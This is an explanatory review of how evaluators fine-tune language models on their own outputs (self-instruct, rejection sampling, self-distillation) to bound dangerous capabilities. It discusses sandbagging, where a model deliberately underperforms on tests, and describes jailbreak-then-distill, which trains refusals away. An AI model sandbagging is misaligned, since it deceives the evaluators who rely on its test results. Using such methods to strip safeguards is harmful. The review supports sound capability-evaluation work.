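# Fine-tuning a language model on its own outputs to find out what it can do

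## Why evaluators fine-tune models, and why training data was thought to be the limit

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next piece and then picking one. Large models learn many skills from their training text, and nobody keeps a list of them, so developers and outside assessors have to find out what the finished model can do. They look most closely at skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as those in biology, chemistry or computer security, because the protections the model needs before release depend on the results.

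The simplest way to find out what a model can do is to give it tasks and grade its answers. This often underestimates the model, so evaluators also *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, and then test it again. But good examples of dangerous work are hard to get. Evaluators can instead have the model under test, the *target model*, write the examples. It attempts the tasks, sometimes inventing the tasks too, and the evaluators train it on some or all of its attempts, which are called *self-generated data*. This sounds circular, because almost all of the training data comes from the model itself. Whether it can work depends on what it means for a model to have a skill that it does not show.

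### What a prompt can miss

The quality of a model's reply depends on the wording of the prompt, the text the model receives, in ways that are hard to predict. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could give better answers, so an evaluator who happened to write like an uneducated user would have underestimated them.

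Greenblatt and colleagues offer working definitions for such cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across inputs that fairly represent the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where "reasonable" rules out any prompt that effectively supplies the skill. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt may tell the model to answer as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary, because the model would then only be looking up the translations. If a working prompt exists but an assessor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from that assessor.

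A skill can therefore be hidden from the company that built the model but known to a hobbyist who found the right prompt. Under these definitions, one successful prompt proves that the model has a skill, but even a thousand failed prompts don't prove that it lacks the skill, because another prompt might work.

Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal, and it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Ten worked examples in the prompt, for instance, would fall somewhere between the role and the dictionary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more formal definition, under which a capability is present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and a range of prompts, stays above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. That suits someone who wants a dependable product, but the average is the wrong measure for a safety assessor, because an attacker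 needs only one prompt that works. The paper allows for this by separating *latent* capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

### Refusing, not showing, and lacking

Suppose three models all score zero on a translation test. The first refuses to translate a chapter of a French detective novel because a character in it dies of poison. The second is given a schoolchild's vocabulary list, full of mistakes, and asked for the next twenty entries. It continues the list with similar mistakes, although it could give the correct words. The third is asked to translate a language whose only dictionary is in an archive and has never been scanned, so rewording the request won't help.

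Guidelines for evaluators from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones, which can look the same in the scores but need different responses. Spurious failures include refusals, formatting errors and half-finished work. A small amount of training or a repair to the surrounding software fixes them, and the fix carries over to nearly every other task. Real failures include missing expertise and faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, which have no obvious fix. METR recommends that evaluators discount spurious failures, either by counting the run as a success or by fixing the fault and running it again. It recommends counting real failures only after an honest attempt to train them away on a separate set of practice tasks. METR described these guidelines as informed guesswork and had not tested whether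 the categories are natural groups.

Developers usually deal with refusals by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version they have trained or modified not to refuse. This solves the problem with the detective novel. It helps less with the vocabulary list, since a model that never declines a task can still do it badly, and it doesn't help with the unscanned dictionary at all.

Ignorance in a model is easiest to see when researchers have produced it on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) from scratch. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but kept their general abilities. They could still use that knowledge when the researchers put it in the prompt, much as a person can use a dictionary to look up a word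 they don't know.

### A floor that has to serve as a ceiling

A safety decision depends more on the most a model could do later than on what it did in a test. To rule out a harm, a developer chooses a measure of it, builds a harmless or simplified task that resembles the real one, raises the model's performance on that task as high as possible, and extrapolates from the result to the harm. Raising the model's performance in this way is called *elicitation*. The word ordinarily covers any attempt, from prompting to fine-tuning, to get the best performance out of a model. In a risk assessment, elicitation must meet a stricter requirement: it must put an upper bound on how well the model might perform once it is in use.

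The bound has to cover two different dangers. The first is that people may prompt the model cleverly, give it tools or retrain it. To test for this, the developer uses a red team, a group hired to play the attackers, and compares its labour and skill with those of real attackers. If a hundred full-time contractors could not get dangerous help out of a model, a lone terrorist probably could not either. The comparison is weaker once the model's weights, its trained parameters, are public, because no red team can represent everyone who will ever work on them, with methods that improve from year to year.

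The other danger, which does not require an attacker, is that a model may do something in deployment that it did not do in the test, perhaps because it was *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its real ability. Comparing one group of people with another does not address this danger. The developer has to argue that a model that holds back on the final test would also have held back on the practice tasks, that the elicitation training penalised it for doing so, and that the penalty removed the underperformance. Elicitation would not correct a model that holds back only on a single important task missing from the practice set.

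No test by itself gives an upper bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the purpose of these tests is to set an upper bound, and that a developer can do so by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would have achieved. The post is right about the purpose. But the buffer is guesswork unless the developer can name what a better-equipped attacker would have that the red team lacked, such as more computing power or training data.

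### Two ways to train, and a way to count

Fine-tuning is now one of the standard ways to avoid underestimating a model, at least in written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to full elicitation in seven of twelve company policies, and describes using fine-tuning to stop a model refusing and to make it better at the task under test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists fine-tuning among the techniques that evaluators may use for this purpose.

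In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator supplies questions with good answers, called demonstrations. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each supplied answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a *verifier* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a human expert or another model.

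Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both fail to bring out a skill that a model has. Supervised fine-tuning may need more demonstrations than anyone has, or may improve only the kinds of problem that the demonstrations cover. Reinforcement learning may never begin to improve the model, because it can make a good answer more likely only after the model has produced one. Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden skills to see how often these failures occur.

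How soon a good answer turns up is a matter of simple probability. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 2%, a single try nearly always fails. With $k=128$ tries, the chance that they all fail is $0.98^{128}$, or roughly 0.075, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. *Pass@k* is the fraction of problems on a test for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

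The measure can distinguish models that have the same average score on one try. Two models might each average 2% on a test of a hundred questions, one because it has a 2% chance on every question, and the other because it always solves the same two and can never solve the rest. At $k=128$, the first model's expected score is about 92%, while the second's is still 2%. Training that raises the odds of good answers could help the first model but would do almost nothing for the second. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts problems into those the model effectively cannot solve, those it solves reliably, and a high-variance zone in between, which the paper treats as the frontier of the model's learning.

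However, a high pass@k can be misleading. Random guessing on four-option questions has a 25% chance of success per try, which gives a pass@10 of about 94%. And a correct answer among 128 attempts is of little use to a person who cannot tell which one it is. Assessors of hazardous skills do use pass@k with small numbers of tries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight AI companies, mentions pass@5 results in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

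### The data budget

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately define possession in terms of prompts. Their definition leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which matter to anyone worried about stolen or published weights. But extending the definition to cover those skills brings back the dictionary problem in a new form. With enough text on a subject, fine-tuning can probably raise a model's score on almost any test of knowledge. If an evaluator trains a model on every published virology paper and its virology score goes up, the result shows little about what the model knew before, because the training was *teaching*, which adds a skill or knowledge the model lacked, rather than eliciting what it already had.

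A *data budget* limits how much outside data may be used to modify the model, and a skill counts as the model's own if someone could bring it out within that limit. The budget can be set by the number of examples or the amount of text. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposed measuring an attack's strength partly by the number of training samples it uses, and urged researchers to look for defences that are guaranteed to take at least a certain number of samples to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the filtered subject. Existing safeguards added after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

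Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why the quantity of data should matter. Before training, a latent skill and an absent one can give identical scores. The difference lies in how much information the training examples must supply. To measure it, they add up the model's surprise at each example the first time it meets it, and subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

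$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th correct answer using the model's current predictions, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average number of bits per answer on new examples. In an invented example, two models train on 100 examples, and both go from 5 bits per answer to 1. The first drops to 1 bit after the first example, so its total is $5+99-100=4$ bits. The second improves evenly, averaging 3 bits per answer, so its total is $300-100=200$ bits. The first needed little more than a hint about what the task was, while the second had to learn it. Donoway and colleagues conclude that actors with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas the need to teach a capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

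Training data for dangerous work seemed hard to get. Few people can do such work well, and those who can have legal and professional reasons not to write hundreds of demonstrations. An attacker without expertise can't write them and can't easily judge someone else's. If a model gives dangerous help only after training on many expert answers, and no plausible attacker has them, the developer has a reason to think the risk is contained.

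Because of the same shortage, an evaluator may be unable to find out what the model would do if the demonstrations existed. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when Anthropic tested Claude 3 in hazardous domains in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They expect the problem to grow, since a model may become better at a task than every human who could demonstrate it.

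But such a budget counts only data from outside, and a target model that writes its own examples may use very little of it. Can training on those examples bring out skills that prompting misses? When does it only increase the frequency of answers the model could already reach in a hundred tries? Does a data budget still limit an attacker who can have the model write the training set?

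## How a model's own outputs are turned into training data

A training example pairs a task with an answer. With self-generated data, the target model writes the answers. Methods differ in where the tasks come from, what selects the pairs to train on, and what extra text is in the model's prompt while it answers.

A small programming problem can show the differences. The task is to take a list of words and return the ones that occur more than once, in the order they first appear. For the list "pear, fig, fig, lime, pear", the correct result is "pear, fig". An easy mistake is to record each word when it repeats, which gives the right words in the wrong order, "fig, pear".

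### Growing tasks from seeds

In 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3 could continue almost any text but was bad at following instructions. When given one, it usually wrote something irrelevant or repetitive and failed to stop at the right point. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with training data that GPT-3 wrote itself. They and their labmates supplied 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example.

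The prompt in each round contained eight instructions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and GPT-3 added new ones. It then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the output first, because inputs written first tended to favor one label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. Simple rules removed new instructions worded too much like one already in the pool, instructions that were too short or too long, and examples whose output merely repeated the input.

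The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Training GPT-3 on them raised its ROUGE-L score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

The repeated-words problem could appear in such a pool even if no person had thought of it. GPT-3 would write the instruction, a list of fruit and a result, and no rule would catch a wrong result such as "fig, pear". One of the researchers checked 200 random examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.

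Data this poor still helped, probably because even a wrong answer shows what answering an instruction looks like. On the 119 tasks, most of the benefit came from the first few hundred instructions. On Donoway and colleagues' account, we would expect such a quick gain if GPT-3 already had most of the skills and only needed to learn that it should use them.

Some methods with "self" in their names use answers written by people. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web pages as the answers, had a model write an instruction that each page might answer, and then had the model pick the best pairs.

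### Keeping the answers that pass

Wrong answers matter more when the goal is to find out how well a model can program. *Rejection sampling* is one way to filter them out. The target model attempts each task many times, a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the accepted attempts. *Expert iteration* repeats this process in rounds, with the newly trained model making the next set of attempts.

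An early version for language models was STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to reason in writing before it answered, but written reasoning was expensive to collect. For a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA, they had 9,741 practice questions, an answer key and ten worked examples. The loop ran as follows:

1. GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, received the worked examples and a new question, and wrote some reasoning and an answer.
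2. If the answer disagreed with the key, the researchers discarded the attempt.
3. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the remaining attempts.
4. The resulting model tried all the questions again, and the loop continued until the score stopped rising.

Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answer key alone, without any reasoning, gave 60%.

Repeating the loop helps because each round can enable the model to solve new problems. When Zelikman and colleagues used the basic loop to train GPT-J to add numbers, the model generally did badly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. But the loop stalls when the model fails every remaining problem, because there is nothing new to train on.

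To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. They called this *rationalization*. The model scored 72.5% with it and 68.8% without it. But when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

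Singh and colleagues used a plainer version of the loop on larger models. For each programming problem, the model wrote 64 programs and the researchers ran them against the problem's test cases. They kept at most ten passing programs per problem, so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to task $x$ passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

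$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where the previous round's model wrote the answers and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to each one. A failed answer contributes zero, so it drops out. Reinforcement learning of the usual kind pursues the same goal but keeps drawing new answers as the weights change, which costs more with a large model.

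Suppose a model solves the repeated-words problem on 20% of its attempts. About 13 of 64 programs pass, and the evaluator keeps ten. If the model succeeds on only 2% of attempts, there is about a 27% chance that all 64 fail, and then the problem adds no training data in that round.

The result also depends on the tests. If every test list contains only one repeated word, a program that returns words in the wrong order passes, and training on it makes the mistake more likely. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, a blind guess is right one time in five, and the bad reasoning given with it then enters the training set. The model also needs some initial ability. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with the older and weaker GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

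Singh and colleagues acknowledge that each new task requires people to collect a fair number of problems and build a verifier. The verifier is easy to build for programming problems, which come with tests. For many dangerous tasks, the only dependable verifier may be an expert, and the evaluator is short of expert time.

### Keeping everything

*Raw self-distillation* omits the verifier. "Distillation" normally means training one model to imitate another, but here the model imitates itself. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took about 10,000 competitive programming problems from an existing collection and had the target model answer each one once. They dropped empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the code.

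If the model's one attempt at the repeated-words problem wrongly returns "fig, pear", that attempt still goes into the training set along with the correct programs for other problems. Scores on a coding benchmark rose for all six models that Zhang and colleagues tried, though it is not obvious why this method should help.

The way the model writes the training answers is part of the explanation. *Temperature* controls how often the model picks a next token other than the most likely one, and *truncation* prevents it from picking very unlikely ones. Zhang and colleagues chose these settings separately for the training answers and the final test. Training on truncated text makes the model less likely to produce the excluded tokens even when truncation is turned off.

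Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sorting program, but the repeated-words problem also shows it. At the start, a programmer might count every word and then go through the list again, or might go through it once and keep notes. Both are reasonable, so some randomness is useful there. But once the program has named its tally `counts`, the next reference to the tally has to be `counts`, and randomness can only do harm. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of position a "fork" and the second a "lock". In their explanation, training removes the unlikely, mistaken tokens at the locks and leaves the reasonable choices at the forks.

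This method takes 10,000 problems from elsewhere, but the model writes all the answers, and none are checked for correctness. Zhang and colleagues also compared many combinations of settings by their scores on the coding benchmark, so the benchmark's test cases had some influence on how they ran the method.

### Having the model mark its own work

An evaluator with no answer key can still filter the answers by asking the target model whether they are right. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took questions in mathematics, science and programming from a public training set, including 9,168 programming questions, and threw away the answers that came with them. The target model wrote up to eight answers to each question and then judged every one in three stages:

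- In the consistency stage, the model read only the answer, guessed what the question had been, and compared its guess with the real question.
- In the factual stage, it looked for false statements and errors of logic.
- In the correctness stage, it judged whether the answer as a whole was right.

In the strictest version, the model repeated each of the three stages five times, and an answer entered the training set only if all fifteen verdicts were favourable. The consistency stage takes two calls to the model each time and the other stages take one, so checking eight answers could take 160 calls.

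The consistency stage might catch the faulty program for repeated words. The model could work back from the code to describe the task as listing words in the order in which they repeat, and then detect that this doesn't match the question.

If a correct program has a 90% chance of passing each of fifteen independent verdicts, it passes all of them only about one time in five ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). Requiring unanimity therefore takes many attempts per question. Lee and Liang found that stricter judging could leave too little to train on when the model wrote few answers.

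However, the verdicts are not independent, because the same model gives them all. Repeating the check removes careless errors but not misunderstandings. If the model regularly misreads "the order in which they first appear" as "the order in which they repeat", it will write the faulty program and then approve it fifteen times. Lee and Liang warn that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes of this kind. The problem is most serious in subjects where nobody on the evaluation team could spot the mistake.

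Voting is a form of self-judgement that takes less work. Singh and colleagues describe how Huang and colleagues used it in 2022 for simple mathematics problems, with the model's most common final answer in place of an answer key. Voting suits questions with short answers, but counting identical programs would not work for the repeated-words problem because two correct programs can look entirely different.

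Even self-verification needs some outside help. Lee and Liang wrote the judging prompts, adapting checks from a benchmark of unsolved questions, and used other benchmarks with known answers to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

### Answering with a prompt, training without it

A good prompt improves a model's answers only while the prompt is present. *Prompt-then-distill* makes the improvement permanent. The model first answers a task with the prompt, then the evaluator removes the prompt and the model trains on the task paired with the better answer.

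The technique began as *context distillation*, a term from Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a model to behave as though a long prompt were always in its context. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved well.

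Fine-tuning the model directly on the prompt would have had a different effect, and Askell and colleagues explain why with a list of numbers. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not initially predict 64, because it has learned to produce the list rather than continue from its end.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general procedure. The developer supplies a stock of tasks, a detailed prompt, a shorter prompt for use after training, and a way of cutting the final answer out of the longer text the model writes. With $c$ for the detailed prompt and $p_0$ for the model before training, and leaving out the cutting step, training maximises

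$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid c,\,x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The model writes $y$ with $c$ in its context, then learns to produce $y$ from $x$ alone. For the repeated-words problem, $c$ might be an instruction to work through a sample list by hand before writing any code. The training example would contain only the problem ($x$) and the finished program ($y$).

Snell and colleagues tested the procedure on ten language tasks, using task inputs that the model had written. The model scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L with the detailed instructions and 9.0 without them, since it had no way of knowing what the task was. After training, it scored 34.7 without them, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The trained model ordinarily cannot exceed the prompted score, but Snell and colleagues note an exception when a developer distils several prompts at once, because the trained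 model can then combine material that would not fit into any one prompt.

Jailbreak-then-distill is a special case that uses a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The evaluator collects answers in which the model complied, leaves the jailbreak out of the training examples, and fine-tunes the model to give those answers to the plain requests. The model then complies by default, instead of only sometimes when jailbroken. The training answers contain only what the model could already write under the jailbreak, so the method mainly reduces refusals and does not supply missing expertise. Evaluators of hazardous skills have used it to prepare models for testing.

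### Training with the answer in view

Several methods from 2026 change which copy of the model does the writing. The target model, known as the student, answers without any help. A second copy, the teacher, has a hint in its prompt and goes through the student's answer token by token, giving the probability of every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

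$$\sum_{t} D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\;p(\cdot\mid x,\,z,\,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $z$ is the hint, $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer before token $t$, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose the student starts to write code that records each word as soon as it repeats. The teacher has a correct program in its prompt, so it should assign that line a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to write it. This corrects the student at the point where it went wrong, whereas a failed test shows only that the program has a mistake somewhere.

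In Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the hint is a verified solution to the problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that the teacher is no larger than the student, so its advantage must come from having the solution. Another method, SDPO, uses a successful answer from the same batch and error messages from failed tests as hints. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists other kinds of hint, including the answer that wins a vote among the model's own attempts, which needs no outside supervision.

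A hint can contain a lot of outside information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Its score on questions about those disasters rose from 0 to 89%. The model wrote its own practice answers, but every fact in them came from the articles, so this was teaching by the definitions used earlier.

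In another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the same model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests by itself and for 100% when given an expert's demonstration for each request. Each demonstration already contained a correct choice, so the model could have copied it. However, they read 50 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which suggests that it was not simply copying.

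In other cases the hint does almost nothing. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated Zhao and colleagues' experiment and varied the hint. The models they used can reason at length before answering, and this mode can be on or off. In the original experiment it was on for the teacher and off for the student. The results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, were as follows, averaged over three mathematics competitions with the student's reasoning mode off:

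| Hint in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's reasoning mode on | Teacher's reasoning mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

Before training, the student scored 19.3%. The teacher did best without a solution. The student had learned to reason at length, which the model already did in its other mode. Adhinarta and colleagues also found that SDPO's gains in programming did not carry over to problems outside the training set.

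An evaluator who uses this kind of method therefore needs to rerun it with the hint removed or swapped. Otherwise, they could mistake a latent capability for one the model learned from an expert, or the reverse.

### Borrowing from a stronger model

All these methods differ from ordinary distillation, in which a stronger model writes the answers, though the procedures can look nearly the same. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) gives the example of Alpaca, a model whose developers used Self-Instruct to generate the tasks but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

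A model can learn more from another model's answers than from its own. When Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model rewrite the answers in their data set, GPT-3 did 10% better after training on them than it had after training on its own answers. Singh and colleagues found that a small version of Google's PaLM 2 learned more mathematics from a large version's solutions than from its own. They attributed this mainly to the large version having solved more of the questions.

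A developer who wants a better product has good reason to train on a stronger model's outputs, but for an evaluator, doing so mixes teaching with elicitation. If a small model writes a correct program for repeated words after training on a large model's programs, it may have learned how from them. The test is still useful if attackers could get the same help.

### What still comes from outside

| Method | Tasks | Answers | Selection | Other outside input |
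|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Target model, starting from 175 human-written seeds | Target model | Fixed rules on wording and length | The worked examples in the seeds |
| Rejection sampling and expert iteration | Existing problem sets | Target model | Answer key or test cases | In STaR, ten worked examples and correct answers as hints |
| Raw self-distillation | Existing problem set | Target model | None, except for empty answers and stubs | Choice of sampling settings |
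| Self-verification | Existing question set | Target model | Target model | Judging prompts, and benchmarks for choosing the final version |
| Context distillation | Target model or an existing set | Target model with a detailed prompt | Usually none | The prompt |
| Self-distillation with a hint | Existing problem sets | Target model, with corrections from a copy that has the hint | Usually none, though SDPO needs tests to find successful answers | Solutions, demonstrations, articles or test results |
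| Jailbreak-then-distill | Evaluator | Target model under a jailbreak | A check that the model complied | The jailbreak |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Any source | Stronger model | Optional | The stronger model's ability |

All of these methods need some input from outside the target model, but some need little. An evaluator could have the model write tasks from a few seed examples, as in Self-Instruct, and then keep every answer, as in raw self-distillation. The only outside input would then be the seeds and some settings.

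The inputs also differ in how much information they can give the model. A pass or fail from a test carries at most one bit, so 64 results on the repeated-words problem carry at most 64 bits. A single expert program can carry far more, and an encyclopedia article can contain facts that the model could never have worked out. If a data budget counts only demonstrations, it is zero for both raw self-distillation and self-verification, although both used thousands of questions from outside sources.

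Those questions also provide useful information. The repeated-words problem shows the model that order matters, which a beginner might not have thought to ask about. In a specialist field, knowing what to ask can be a large part of the expertise. A model can write its own questions, as in Self-Instruct, but Wang and colleagues expected that method to help most with tasks that are common in the model's training text and to be less reliable with unusual ones.

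## What theory says a model can learn from its own outputs

Suppose an evaluator samples answers from a model at its ordinary settings, with no special prompt or hint, and trains the model on all of them. The mathematics of this case is short, and the other methods are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

### Why unaltered samples cancel out

The model can begin the repeated-words problem in two ways. Suppose it counts every word first with probability 0.7, and goes through the list once while keeping notes with probability 0.3 (all the numbers here are invented). A single adjustable parameter sets these probabilities.

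Training on a counting program pushes this number up by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on a single-pass program pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.7. The rarer program pushes harder because it surprises the model more. But it also turns up less often, so the average push is

$$0.7\times 0.3 \;-\; 0.3\times 0.7 \;=\; 0.$$

The same thing happens with any number of answers and any number of weights. Training on an answer $y$ moves the weights $\theta$ along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the probabilities cancel:

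$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Zhang and colleagues use this identity to show that plain self-training has no expected effect at the first step. The result applies when the answers come from exactly the model's current distribution, and it describes only the average over many possible batches.

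An actual batch is finite. Ten samples from the invented model split exactly seven to three only about 27% of the time, so most batches push the model one way or the other. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when every step draws fresh samples from the updated model. The weights move randomly, with no preferred direction, but on average the answers become less varied.

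The invented model shows why. *Entropy* measures variety in bits, and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88. A random push to 80/20 lowers the entropy to 0.72, and one to 60/40 raises it to 0.97. The average of those two is 0.85, which is below the starting value. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove the general result, provided that entropy curves downward along every possible update, as it does here. By their argument, variety should also fall when training pushes the model away from every sample, since those pushes average to zero too. This drift does not depend on whether the answers are right.

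When a model trains repeatedly on one batch, the identity no longer applies after the first step, because the batch now comes from an older version of the model. Further training pulls the model towards whatever that batch happened to contain. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models for forty passes over about 5 million tokens of their own text in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, and some scores rose even when the text came from unmodified sampling.

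### Every method has a target

Any more systematic change has to come from altering which answers the model trains on. Let $q(y)$ be the distribution that the training answers come from. The average training loss is then

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The first term is the entropy of $q$, which training cannot change. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the model is from $q$ and is zero only when the two agree. Training therefore moves the model towards $q$, so we can find the best a method can achieve by working out its $q$.

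With unaltered samples, $q$ is the model itself. In Zhang and colleagues' raw self-distillation, $q$ is the model with its temperature changed and unlikely tokens removed. They show that training pushes down each removed token at every step with a force equal to the token's current probability, so the force weakens but never reaches zero.

That can matter a lot in a long answer. Suppose a program has twenty places where only one token is right, and the model gets each of them right 98% of the time. The probability that it gets all twenty right is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If training raises 98% to 99.5%, that probability rises to 90%, even though the training adds no information about programming. The gain depends on the unlikely tokens being mostly mistakes. Where the model's most likely token is a mistake, the same training makes that mistake more common.

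### What a prompt can pass on

In prompt-then-distill, including jailbreak-then-distill, $q$ is the distribution of answers that the model gives with the special prompt. The trained model can therefore score no higher than the prompted model. If the prompt raises the score on the training tasks from 20% to 60%, a model that imitates those answers perfectly also scores 60%.

The ceiling applies only to one round of training and the tasks in it. After training, an evaluator can put the prompt back and see whether it helps again. The evaluator can also add a filter, which changes the target.

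The ceiling also depends on what the prompt contains. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy of the model an expert's answer as a hint and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answer, this leaves some probability on other reasonable wordings, but the improvement still comes from the expert.

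A prompt can also give the model more time to work. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model first learns to revise an attempt after a verifier has marked it right or wrong. It then trains to give that kind of revised answer on its first attempt. At best, its first attempts become as good as the revisions it previously made after seeing the verifier's verdict.

Perfect imitation may be impossible, though. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results showing that a model cannot always give an immediate answer to a problem it can solve with a long chain of written reasoning. This is a risk when the evaluator removes the reasoning from the training examples, as Snell and colleagues did. A model that needs to work through a sample list before it can write the repeated-words program may be unable to write it without that step, however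 long it trains.

### What a filter can pass on

Rejection sampling has a much higher ceiling. Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. The accepted answers follow the distribution

$$q(y)=p(y\mid \text{accepted})=\frac{p(y)\,r(y)}{a},\qquad a=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y),$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If the verifier makes no mistakes, a model that matches this target solves the problem every time, even if it used to solve it once in a hundred attempts.

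The filter doesn't change the balance among the accepted answers. If the model wrote correct counting programs twice as often as correct single-pass ones, it still does. Every accepted answer becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/a$, so the distance between the old distribution and the target is simply

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\log_2\frac{1}{a}\ \text{bits},$$

a result that Huang, Yan and colleagues prove in a more general setting. The average number of attempts needed for each kept answer is also $1/a$.

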